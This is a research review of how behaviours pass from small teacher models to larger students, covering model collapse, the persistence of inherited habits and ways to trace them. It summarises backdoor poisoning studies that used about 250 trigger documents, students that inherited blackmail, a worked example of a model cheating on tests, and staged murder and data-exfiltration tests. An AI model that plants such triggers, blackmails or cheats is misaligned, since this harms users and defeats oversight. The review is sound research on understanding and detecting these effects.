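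The number of labels can limit imitation in the same way. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse linear students that train until they fit every label, with no early stopping and no penalty on large parameters. Such a student beats its teacher only when it has enough labels to learn enough of the truth, but not so many that it also takes in the teacher's noise.

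Zeinalpour and Najafi then gave the student more features than its teacher, and found that the effect of size depends on whether labels or features are scarcer. If labels are scarcer, making the student wider does no harm, but too many labels still eliminate its advantage over the teacher. If features are scarcer, the student has to exceed a minimum width to beat its teacher, and extra labels help.

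In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a small neural network behaved much as this theory predicts when trained on labels from a teacher that was right 85.1% of the time. With 75 labels, the student fitted them all and was about as accurate as the teacher on new data. With 2,000, it did better than the teacher. With 20,000, it improved early in training and then got worse. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) derives a milder result for a pretrained student, which improves early and then levels off at a point set by the noise in the teacher's labels.

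Regularisation can change how much the student inherits. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses students trained with a penalty on large parameters. In some settings, the student's error falls with more data at the best possible rate even though the teacher's doesn't fall at all. The argument for full imitation therefore applies to students trained without regularisation, and regularisation matters more when a larger student is trained on many labels.

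### Mixing a small model's data with real data

Developers usually mix machine-made labels with real ones, perhaps hoping that enough real data will outweigh the errors. This roughly works when the errors are random. According to *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025), if a share η of yes-or-no labels is flipped at random and training corrects for the known flip rate, D noisy labels are worth about D(1 − 2η)² clean ones. A million labels with 20% flipped are then worth about 360,000 clean ones, and the developer can make up the loss by collecting more labels.

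Systematic errors behave differently. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, study a linear model that learns to predict a number from d features. Most of its n training examples follow the true rule, with weights w. A share p comes from a synthetic source that follows a slightly different rule, with weights w + δ. The inputs look the same in both cases, so the model can't tell which examples to distrust. With plenty of data it settles on the average of the two rules:

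$$(1-p)\,w + p\,(w+\delta) = w + p\,\delta$$

Its weights are therefore off by pδ. If c² is the average squared difference between the two rules' predictions and σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, the test error is approximately

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

More data shrinks the first term but not the second. Take 100 features, σ² = c² = 1 and a synthetic share of 1%. With 10,000 examples, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.0001, so the synthetic data adds only about 1% to the error. With 100 million examples, the first term falls to 0.000001 while the second stays at 0.0001, so the error is about a hundred times what it would be with real data alone.

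Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse because even 1% synthetic data can stop a larger training set from helping. "Collapse" here means only that the error stops falling, and with a small share of decent synthetic data, it stops at a very low level. The formula also assumes that the synthetic rule stays equally wrong however much data the developer collects.

To study size, they gave the model a limited number of random features and varied that number. The effect of size depended on whether the features outnumbered the training examples. When examples outnumbered features and the synthetic data was poor, it harmed larger models more. Li and Cai's formula would suggest this, since a student with more features can fit more of the error in its labels. Once features outnumbered examples, the harm could be smaller for larger models, although it never disappeared. In one experiment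 with 500 examples, the largest models did best when the synthetic data was good, but a medium size was best when the data was poor.

Dohmatob and colleagues also tested small-to-large training with language models. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters wrote children's stories, and students with 124, 166 and 204 million parameters trained on those stories alone. The larger students predicted human-prompted test stories better than the small one when trained on fewer than about 10 billion tokens, but worse when trained on more than about 30 billion. The theory had predicted that the students' ranking would reverse with more data.

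The largest student had only about 1.6 times as many parameters as its teacher. The three students differed only in their number of layers, and depth may be a special case. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) put random tokens into the training text and counted how many runs broke down. Larger models broke down more often, mostly because they had more layers. Widening a model from 542 million to 3.4 billion parameters made little difference. A run that breaks down hasn't inherited anything, so the study doesn't explain the GPT-2 result, but it suggests that making a student deeper could have different effects from making it wider.

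Lu and Liu tested a much wider range of sizes and included real text in the training. Their teacher had 0.7 billion parameters and supplied soft labels for students with up to 8 billion, all trained on 50 billion tokens. The table shows how much each student improved over the same model trained on real text alone, with a minus sign where it did worse. The first two columns of results measure how well the student predicted text.

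| Student | Text like the training data | Other kinds of text | 15 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | +0.1% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 1.7 billion | −0.3% | +1.6% | +0.7% |
| 3.8 billion | −1.8% | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| 8 billion | −3.2% | +1.4% | −0.3% |

On text like the training data, a small teacher harms the student's performance, and the harm grows steadily with the student's size. On other kinds of text, every student improved, with no clear trend by size. The benchmark gains are smaller for larger students, though differences of a few tenths of a percent mean little here.

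A larger student loses more in the first column at least partly because it would be better than the teacher if trained on real text alone. Trained that way, the 8-billion-parameter student had a perplexity of 9.0, compared with the teacher's 14.9 (lower is better). Learning to imitate the teacher therefore hurts this student more than it would hurt one that was no better than the teacher. For the three larger students, the best weight on the teacher's labels was always 0.2, the lowest that Lu and Liu tried, so an even lower weight might have done less harm. Another way to limit the harm is to use the small teacher only early in pretraining, as Rawat and colleagues did.

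### Rare errors in large datasets

A larger student usually trains on more data, so a fixed number of bad examples makes up a smaller share of it, but research on deliberate sabotage suggests that this may not protect the student. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added corrupted documents to the data to make the models write gibberish whenever their input contained a particular phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not. The effect was about equally strong in the largest and smallest models, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

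In fine-tuning, too, the number of corrupted examples mattered far more than their share. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

These experiments had no teacher, and the corruption was very different from an unintentional labelling mistake. The planted phrase appeared only in the corrupted documents, so no clean document contradicted them. A small teacher, by contrast, mostly makes errors on ordinary inputs, for which real data supplies plenty of correct examples. The researchers also tested only a few narrow behaviours.

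The closest parallel is probably a consistent, unintended error on something rare. Suppose a small speech recogniser always misspells an unusual surname, and the surname appears 250 times in its transcripts and nowhere else in the data. Adding a million hours of other speech would give the student no examples of the correct spelling, but a few dozen correct transcripts of the name might fix the error.

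It is less clear whether size itself makes a model more susceptible. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) fine-tuned models of several families on data with harmful examples mixed in. Larger models learned the harmful behaviour faster on average, but Gemma 2 probably showed the opposite trend. If so, how developers build or train a model must matter as well as its size.

### Traits that need ability

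Some traits, such as blackmail, require skill. A larger student may therefore display a trait that a smaller one couldn't act on, even if both picked up the same tendency. This may partly explain why Nemotron blackmailed after training on Gemma's answers while smaller students rarely did, although those students differed in other ways too.

It helps to separate how often a model notices an opportunity from how often it then acts:

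$$P(\text{behaviour}) = P(\text{notices}) \times P(\text{acts} \mid \text{notices})$$

A small teacher might notice a chance to cheat on 2% of tasks and take half of those chances, so it would cheat on 1% of tasks. A larger student might notice a chance on 80% of tasks and take a quarter of them, so it would cheat on 20%. The student would be half as willing to cheat when it noticed a chance, but would cheat twenty times as often. Someone who tested only the teacher would see almost nothing wrong, and someone who compared only the overall rates would wrongly conclude that the student was more willing to cheat.

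On-policy distillation has a different kind of threshold. In this method, the student writes its own answers and is trained on the teacher's probabilities for them. It gets feedback only on what it writes, so it has little chance to learn a mistake it never makes. *ErrOPD* (2026) tested this with teachers that made a particular error. Qwen3 students that already made the error in at least 0.11% of their answers soon made it at least half as often as the teacher. Students that started at 0.05% or below didn't pick it up. With Qwen3.5-4B as the student, the threshold was between 0.09% and 0.33%.

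A student that rarely made its teacher's error before training sometimes still learned it. One student often continued past the end of a list, while its teacher tended to end lists too early. Training on the teacher's labels corrected the student's error but made it end lists too early as well. Labels from a teacher without that fault corrected the student just as well, without teaching it to stop early.

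If similar thresholds hold for students much larger than their teachers, a larger student could inherit some behaviours less and others more under this kind of training. It would seldom make a small model's simpler mistakes on its own, so it would rarely pick them up. It would be more likely to produce behaviour that takes some skill, such as finding a loophole in a test, which a teacher that favoured it could then reinforce.

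## Does the inheritance survive later training and new model generations?

After training a student on a teacher's labels, a developer usually puts it through more fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then starts work on its successor. An inherited habit can survive all of this, because later training may do nothing to discourage it and the successor can pick it up from text the student wrote. But a larger model can lose most of a small teacher's influence if it trains on enough real data afterwards.

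### Why later training can leave a habit alone

Suppose a student predicts a number as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₂ is 1 for recordings made on a bad phone line and 0 for all others. A small teacher has taught it a wrong value for w₂. Each new example changes w₂ in proportion to the prediction error multiplied by x₂. If the developer continues training on studio recordings, x₂ is always 0, so w₂ stays wrong no matter how many there are. In a real network, the same parameters serve many purposes, so training on one task often changes behaviour on another. But data that leaves a behaviour unspecified doesn't consistently push against it.

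Reinforcement learning has a similar blind spot. The model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Let p be the share of answers that show a habit, r₁ the average reward of those answers and r₀ the average reward of the rest. The overall average reward is R = pr₁ + (1 − p)r₀. If a parameter z sets p through the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, then

$$\frac{dR}{dz} = p(1-p)(r_1 - r_0)$$

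When the habit makes no difference to the reward, the right side is zero. Rewarding correct final answers in mathematics therefore does not push a model to apologise less. The push is also weak for rare habits, because the factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.01.

*PRIOR* (2026) reports results that fit this formula. Models first learned to call tools from example solutions, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded only the outcome. Whether they kept starting tool calls depended on whether using a tool succeeded more often than working without one.

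A habit can also return after later training has weakened it, if the model's own outputs become training data.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how this happened with a harmless habit. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose was "Nerdy", a playful and enthusiastic mentor. OpenAI rewarded the model in training for answers in that style, but the reward also unintentionally favoured metaphors about creatures. OpenAI later compared answers to the same problems and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without.

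The first clear sign of the habit came after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. It became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as a response without that personality.

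The remaining third of the mentions came in conversations with users who hadn't chosen Nerdy. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. For example, if the rate with the prompt doubled from 2% to 4%, the rate without it might go from 0.02% to 0.04%. The same parameters produce both kinds of answer, so rewarding one can change the other.

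OpenAI uses some of its models' answers as fine-tuning data, and a search of the data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared too often, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never launched with a Nerdy personality. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added a standing instruction, reproduced in Willison (2026), not to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the parameters, and OpenAI published a command for running Codex without the instruction.

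The case involves successive models in one line, not a much smaller annotator labelling data for a larger model. OpenAI hasn't reported on a version of GPT-5.5 trained without the creature examples, so we can't tell how much of the recurrence came from the old rollouts and how much from the reward. Still, a small annotator with a verbal tic could start the same loop if the larger model learned the tic from the labels and then wrote some of the fine-tuning data for its successor.

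### Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning?

The goblins began in reinforcement learning, but many other behaviours seem to be settled before it. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, published by Google DeepMind in June 2026, compared two versions each of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. One version had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, while the other was the finished product, which had also been through reinforcement learning.

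The tests covered several kinds of behaviour:

- choices in ethical dilemmas, and whether the model noticed that it was in a test
- unsafe answers to harmful requests, and refusals of harmless requests that looked harmful
- cheating on a programming task scored by a timing script
- behaviour on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users.

On all of them, the models that had only been fine-tuned behaved much like the finished ones. The hereditary traits described earlier also came from answers used in fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning can't be relied on to remove them.

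The experiment compared each model with itself and didn't test whether a teacher's size matters. The researchers don't extend the finding to other model families, and they warn that many of the behaviours their automatic graders flagged in the user data were probably false alarms. Reinforcement learning may still be able to change these behaviours, since by the formula above they would change little if Google's rewards hardly depended on them.

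Reinforcement learning may also preserve more of a model than fine-tuning does. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on science questions in both ways, then examined which attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, the model relied on. After reinforcement learning, the model shared more of these heads with the original. Fine-tuning taught the task faster but reorganised more of the model and made it forget more. One explanation, which *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) recounts from earlier research, is that a model learning from its own answers tends towards the solution closest to its starting point. An inherited habit is part of that starting point, which is a reason to expect it to last, but neither paper tested this.

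*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence from earlier work that reinforcement learning can partly undo the drift that fine-tuning caused, but can also amplify a pattern from pretraining until one kind of answer dominates.

Reinforcement learning can thoroughly override earlier training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tested copies of a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active. The copies had different midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, which for some copies included documents about a charter of principles. After supervised fine-tuning, the copies behaved very differently from one another. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, they all behaved in roughly the same way, choosing profit slightly more often than not.

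When the researchers let the models reason in writing during reinforcement learning, the model trained on text about the charter often discussed its principles, sometimes word for word, and then chose against them. Its behaviour had changed, but it had retained what it learned earlier, so different later training might restore a trait that seems lost.

### Washing a trait out with clean data

Ordinary fine-tuning can remove an inherited trait even when none of the new examples concern it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) tested this on a Qwen3-32B student trained on answers written by Claude Opus. Those answers took a philosophical view of impermanence, and learning from them made the student less likely to commit murder or smuggle out data in staged tests. The researchers then fine-tuned the student on general instructions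 paired with Qwen's own answers.

At the worst point, the student had lost 88% of the improvement. For example, if Claude's answers had cut the misbehaviour rate from 50% to zero, the rate would have been back at 44%. Another version, which had first been midtrained on documents about the same philosophy, lost only 39%. The difference is large but uncertain, because each figure comes from a single training run.

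This seems to conflict with the argument that a habit survives training unless something in the training works against it. Qwen's answers probably did work against the trait, because they carried Qwen's old habits even on unrelated subjects. Data written by a model can carry that model's habits even when it looks clean. In Google DeepMind's experiments, for example, students still picked up blackmail after the team deleted the role-play answers.

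The order of training also mattered. Training on Claude's answers alone had damaged the student's ability on hard science questions. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed Qwen's own answers with Claude's from the start, the student kept most of that ability and the new trait. Adding Qwen's answers only afterwards restored the ability, but the trait faded. The trait was about as durable with LoRA as with full fine-tuning.

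Claude Opus is presumably much larger than the student, though Anthropic hasn't published its size, and the inherited trait was one the developer wanted. An unwanted trait from a small teacher might fade in the same way, but these experiments didn't test that, or whether the trait would survive reinforcement learning.

### A small teacher at the start of pretraining

The greater durability after midtraining fits research, cited in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, showing that behaviours acquired in pretraining are harder to remove than those acquired later. The best direct test found that the harm from a small teacher's labels in pretraining can disappear, even though this research suggests that harm would last longest when the labels are used at that stage.

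Rawat and colleagues pretrained a 2.8-billion-parameter model in three ways, each for 208,000 steps. The first run used only real text. The second combined real text with soft labels from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher throughout. The third did the same for the first 36,000 steps, then switched to real text alone. Log perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better.

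| Training of the larger model | Log perplexity at 36,000 steps | Log perplexity at the end | Average on 28 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text only | 2.011 | 1.868 | 47.32 |
| Teacher's labels throughout | 2.160 | 2.071 | 44.39 |
| Teacher's labels at first, then real text only | 2.160 | 1.863 | 47.94 |

At 36,000 steps, the students that had used the teacher's labels were clearly worse at predicting text than the one that hadn't, though their single most probable token was right slightly more often. The student that kept using the labels stayed behind. The one that switched caught up completely and finished slightly ahead. (Part of the early gap may be easy to reverse, because the researchers flattened the teacher's probabilities before using them, and a student that copies flattened probabilities will look too unsure of everything.)

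The student that had a teacher only at first recovered even on examples the teacher couldn't handle. On the hardest articles in a summarisation test, the student trained only on real text scored 0.71 at 36,000 steps, while both students with a teacher scored 0.58. By the end of training, the student trained only on real text scored 0.97, the one with a teacher throughout scored 0.74, and the one with a teacher only at first scored 0.99. This last student also kept its advantage after fine-tuning, solving 34.87% of GSM8K's mathematics problems against 31.84% for the student that never had a teacher.

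The teacher in this experiment was more than half the student's size. *Late-to-Early Training* went much further, with a student of 1.4 billion parameters and a teacher about a tenth as large. The teacher didn't supply labels in the usual sense. Instead, the method trained an early layer of the student to produce internal values similar to those of the teacher's last layer, and gradually reduced the weight on this goal:

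$$\text{loss at step } s = \text{loss on real text} - \lambda_0\,\max\!\left(0,\; 1-\frac{s}{S}\right)\times\text{similarity to the teacher}$$

Here λ₀ is the starting weight and S is the step at which the teacher's influence ends. Halfway to step S, the weight is half of λ₀. The method uses an early layer so that later layers can improve on what the teacher provides.

On nine benchmarks, the 1.4-billion-parameter student averaged 43.6%, compared with 41.6% for ordinary training and 41.4% when the small teacher supplied soft labels throughout. With a 7-billion-parameter student, the averages were 45.5%, 43.3% and 42.2%. A starting weight above 0.1 tied the student too closely to the teacher and hurt its performance. Aligning a middle or late layer also worked less well, and the student's predictions got worse just after the teacher's influence ended. The results show that a small teacher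 can help early in training, but these students trained on only about 20 billion tokens, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain after a full-length pretraining run.

Early teachers can succeed even though what a model learns in pretraining is durable. After the switch, Rawat and colleagues' student trained on roughly 450 billion tokens of real text, which included correct examples of almost everything the teacher had got wrong. No fine-tuning dataset could cover that much. But the experiments measured average ability rather than particular habits, so a rare error that the real text never contradicts could have survived in all of these students.

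### Ten generations of owls

When each model writes the training data for the next, a trait lasts only if every new model learns it from that data. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tracked a preference for owls through ten such steps in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and passed on only its filtered number lists, as in the subliminal learning experiments. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those lists, used it to generate numbers for another fresh copy, and so on.

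The first model named owls in every answer to questions about animals. After one step the rate was 55.6%, averaged over three separate chains, and after ten it was 21.1%. The original model never named an owl in 300 answers. Each of the last nine steps kept about 90% of the preference on average. If every step had kept only 55.6%, as the first did, less than 0.3% would have been left at the end.

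Vo and colleagues also measured how far each student's internal activations had moved from the original model's in the same direction as the activations of the teachers that preferred owls. In one of the later layers, the tenth generation still showed about 58% of the teacher's shift.

The tenth-generation students stopped naming owls entirely when the researchers removed Qwen's default system prompt, which had been present throughout training, but the internal shift was still there for every question. Adding a student's average shift to the activations of an untouched model made that model name owls in 18.9% of its answers, even without the system prompt.

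Teacher and student were always the same size and started from the same parameters, the easiest conditions for passing on a hidden preference. The researchers also chose two of the three chains because their teachers produced many usable numbers. Another teacher trained in the same way produced so few that its chain ended. A chain from small models to ever larger ones would probably lose such a preference much sooner, because so little of it passes between models with different starting parameters.

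Vo and colleagues cite a 2026 study of traits that are visible in the text, in which Roe and colleagues also restarted from the original model each time. Seven traits faded or held steady over the rounds. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the writing got worse.

### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed that models trained on their predecessors' output first lose the rarer parts of the original data and can end up producing almost the same thing every time. The researchers call this model collapse.

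The main cause is that every dataset is finite. If a model uses a certain phrase once in 1,000 sentences and generates 1,000 sentences to train its successor, the phrase has a 37% chance of not appearing at all (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If it doesn't appear, a successor trained only on those sentences won't learn it or pass it on. This mainly affects rare phrases, since common ones almost never go missing by chance.

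The same thing happens to variety in general. Suppose each generation estimates the variance of some quantity, such as sentence length, from its predecessor's output and then writes with that variance. Because the sample is finite, the estimate is sometimes too low and sometimes too high. To keep the arithmetic simple, say that each generation multiplies the variance by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, which is right on average. Starting from a variance of 1, there are four equally likely results after two generations:

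- 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75
- 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75
- 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25

The average variance is still 1, but the variance has shrunk in three of the four chains. After 20 generations with ten errors in each direction, it is 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06. In a few chains the variance grows very large, which keeps the average at 1, but in a typical chain it approaches zero. Shumailov and colleagues prove that, when each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous one, the variance goes to zero with probability 1.

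They then tested language models with 125 million parameters. The first generation was fine-tuned on real Wikipedia-based text and had a perplexity of 34. Each later generation was fine-tuned on text that its predecessor had written. When no real text was kept, the later generations' perplexity was 20 to 28 points worse. When every generation also received a random 10% of the original data, perplexity worsened only slightly.

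All of these models were the same size. A larger student wouldn't fix the main cause, because it can't recover a phrase that is missing from its data unless it learned the phrase elsewhere. A large pretrained model often has learned it elsewhere, so this experiment is better evidence about a closed chain than about a single round of labels from a small model.

### Keeping the original data

Developers seldom throw away their old data when they train a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each generation with adding the new synthetic data to everything collected so far. They pretrained chains of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, with a fresh model of the same size each time. When they replaced the data, each generation predicted the original stories worse than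 the one before. When they let it accumulate, the models stayed as good or got better. (The "original" stories had themselves been written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so no human text was involved.)

The larger size of accumulated datasets does not fully explain the difference. When the researchers replaced the old data with an equally large amount of new synthetic data, the models still got worse, but more slowly. Accumulation also worked for a model that generates molecular shapes. For pictures of faces, it slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

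A linear model explains the difference. Let Eᵢ be the error that the noise in generation i's labels would cause in a model trained on those labels alone. When data accumulates, generation i contributes only one part in i of the training set, and the error of generation n works out as

$$E_1 + \frac{E_2}{2} + \frac{E_3}{3} + \dots + \frac{E_n}{n}$$

If the errors are independent and each has an average square of v, the average squared error is

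$$v\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v \approx 1.64\,v$$

When new data replaces the old, each generation adds as much error as the first model had, v, so the total after n generations is nv. After ten generations the error is 10v, compared with 1.55v when data accumulates. With accumulation, the error never exceeds 1.64v, however many generations follow.

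This guarantee requires errors to be independent across generations, and systematic errors are not. Suppose only the second generation's labels contain a mistake of size δ, perhaps because a small annotator wrote them. By the first formula, every later model is wrong by δ/2. The mistake stays that size because each new model repeats it in the labels it writes. If every generation adds the same mistake, the total is δ(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which reaches 1.9δ after ten generations and grows slowly without limit. Fresh human data would dilute the mistake, but the theory assumes none is added.

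Random errors can do harm even when the total error stays bounded. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that accumulating large amounts of synthetic data leaves the final model worse than one trained purely on real data. Dohmatob and colleagues describe a similar limit within a single generation, called strong model collapse, in which even 1% synthetic data can stop a larger dataset from improving the model.

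## How can inherited traits be traced and reduced?

A developer who finds an odd habit in a large model will want to know which labels it came from. If nobody recorded which model wrote each label, the developer has to look for traces of the teacher in the student. Most tracing methods identify a teacher without showing which of its habits the student took on. Developers need other tools to find those habits, and different ones to remove them.

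### Traces in the student's grammar

A student can write like its teacher without using the same words. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on the answers of one of five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tried to identify that model from GPT-2's own writing.

The obvious methods of identifying a student's teacher failed. When Llama 3 8B was the teacher for news summaries, the student's summaries were slightly more similar to those of Llama 3 70B (a score of 0.68) than to the teacher's (0.67). Choosing the candidate that assigned the highest probability to the student's text didn't work either. Gemma 2, for instance, assigned very low probabilities to some of its own student's summaries.

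Sequences of parts of speech worked better. "The quiet town of" and "a new method for" share no words, but both run determiner, adjective, noun, preposition. Wadhwa and colleagues took the 50 most common four-part patterns in the teachers' writing and trained a simple classifier to recognise each teacher by them. Applied to the students' writing, it named the right teacher roughly 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the dataset, where guessing would give 20%. (The paper's text and its results table differ by a few points.)

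That is well above chance but too unreliable to settle a dispute. The classifier also always picks one of the five candidates, even if the real teacher is a sixth model. Every teacher was far larger than GPT-2. A student larger than its teacher has already learned better patterns of its own, and may keep less of the teacher's grammar.

### Comparison with an earlier version

A much stronger signal appears when the investigator also has a version of the student from before it trained on the teacher's answers. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (not the Rawat and colleagues who studied small teachers in pretraining), measure how well both versions predict each candidate teacher's answers. If ℓ is the average loss per token, a candidate's score is

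$$\text{score} = \ell_{\text{earlier version}} - \ell_{\text{student}}$$

Suppose the earlier version has a loss of 2.0 on teacher A's answers and 1.2 on teacher B's, and the student has losses of 1.4 and 1.1. The student predicts B's answers better because B's text is more predictable. But its loss fell by 0.6 on A's answers and by only 0.1 on B's, so A is more likely to be the teacher.

The researchers trained students of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on answers from teachers of 8, 70 and about 120 billion, and kept the 19 students that had improved. The method identified the right teacher from four candidates every time. The student's loss alone, without the comparison, almost never identified two of the three teachers. In one test, 32 training examples were enough to identify each teacher.

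The method also worked on seven publicly released models that had learned from DeepSeek R1, with ten candidate teachers and unknown training prompts. But it needed R1's written reasoning, and never identified R1 when the researchers used only its final answers. Unusual instructions to the teacher also reduced accuracy, to 50% in one set of students.

Deciding whether any of the candidates taught a student is harder than picking the best match, because it requires a cut-off for how far the top candidate must lead, and the right cut-off depends on the teacher. Decisions were 82.9% accurate for new students of teachers used to set the cut-off, and 60.5% accurate for students of a teacher that wasn't. Rawat, Chen and colleagues therefore treat their most newsworthy result, a strong match between R1 and the later of two versions of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, as preliminary. Another reason for their caution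 is that the candidate teachers may have learned from one another.

Some teachers pass on more distinctive traits. OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusual Unicode characters more often than other models do, and students trained on o1's answers learned to assign higher probability to those characters. The effect was at least 50% larger in each of four such students than in any of the nine comparison models.

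All these students were smaller than their teachers. A developer who trains a large model on a small one's labels at least has the earlier version, which an outside investigator may not have.

### Watermarks

A developer can also deliberately add a watermark to the labels. A text watermark is a slight statistical bias in word choice that only someone with a secret key can detect. In one common design, the key and the last few tokens select a quarter of the vocabulary, the "green" tokens, and the model makes those somewhat more probable at that position. The selection changes at every step, so readers don't notice the bias. Someone with the key can count the green tokens and find more than chance would produce.

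Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, tested whether a student picks up this bias. Their most sensitive test runs the teacher's watermarked text through the student and checks how often the student's own prediction for the next token is green. A model that never trained on watermarked text should choose green a quarter of the time. Over 10,000 predictions that means about 2,500, with a standard deviation of

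$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 43$$

If the student predicts 2,700 green tokens, that count is 4.6 standard deviations above the expected number, and chance alone would produce a count that high about twice in a million tests. A reader could not notice a shift from 25% to 27% in any single answer.

The watermark test must exclude tokens that the student could have copied from its context, and count each repeated combination only once. Without those precautions, one version of the test produced overwhelming false positives on models that had never been trained on watermarked text.

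The teacher was a Llama 2 chat model and the student was a model from the first Llama series, each with 7 billion parameters. When 5% of the student's fine-tuning data carried the watermark, the test detected it with a false-alarm probability below 1 in 100,000, even though the researchers used none of the training examples. When they could see only the student's written answers, they needed about 10% of the data to carry the watermark.

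Sander and colleagues also trained a 13-billion-parameter student on the small teacher's answers, all of them watermarked this time. The trace was as strong as in the 7-billion-parameter student, with false-alarm probabilities of about 10⁻³³ and 10⁻³². So at least one meaningless habit can pass from a smaller model to a larger one without weakening, though this student was less than twice the teacher's size. The two Llama series had different pretraining data, so the effect doesn't depend on a shared starting point, as a preference hidden in random numbers largely does. Any student can learn the watermark because it is a pattern in the text itself.

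The trace also survived further training. When a student trained on 10% watermarked data was fine-tuned again on human-written text, the false-alarm probability rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still overwhelming evidence that it had learned from watermarked text. Fine-tuning with a form of LoRA left a weaker trace than training every parameter did. Testing in a different language from the training text weakened the evidence a great deal, because a student that learned from English text has seen few of the relevant word combinations in other languages.

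*TextSeal* (2026) extends the result to reasoning, using three kinds of watermark in worked solutions. All three passed to the students, which improved as much at mathematics as students trained on unmarked solutions. However, Rawat, Chen and colleagues cite research showing that later training can often weaken or remove watermarks.

A watermark also requires the teacher to have some choice in what it outputs. A teacher that writes paragraphs can choose among many equally good words, but one that sorts emails into "spam" and "harmless" can't favour green tokens without making mistakes. A teacher that produces transcripts has only slightly more freedom. For labels like these, a developer has to rely on records.

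### When a model gives another model's name

Chatbots sometimes introduce themselves as a competitor's product. This is weak evidence that one company trained on the other's outputs, though people often take it as proof. The web has many published conversations in which an assistant gives its name, so a model can learn in pretraining that assistants tend to be called ChatGPT, even if its developer never used ChatGPT as a teacher.

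In a made-up example, 20 of 100 chatbots were trained on a certain teacher's answers. When asked, 6 of those 20 sometimes give the teacher's name, and so do 8 of the other 80, which picked it up from the web. A chatbot that gives the name therefore has a 6 in 14 chance (43%) of having been trained on that teacher, up from 20% before anyone asked. Of the 86 chatbots that never give the name, 14 (16%) were also trained on that teacher. Since 16% is close to the original 20%, never giving the name is very weak evidence that a chatbot wasn't trained on that teacher.

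Names are also easy to add and remove. Developers routinely include fine-tuning examples that state the model's name. Conmy's filter on names stopped a student from calling itself Gemma but left it with its teacher's gloom. A developer who fixes the name may therefore wrongly conclude that the other inherited traits are gone too.

### Finding the trait and the examples behind it

Knowing which model was the teacher narrows the search for an inherited trait but doesn't identify the trait. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* notes that there is still no reliable way to predict which hidden traits a training process will pass on, and that one effective remedy works only if the developer already knows the trait.

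One way to trace inherited traits is to examine the student's internal activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, and the differences revealed the subject. This method should help a developer who has fine-tuned on one kind of label and wants to know what else the student inherited. A broad set of labels, such as answers to 20,000 assorted prompts, will probably leave a trace that is harder to read, because it moves the activations in many directions at once.

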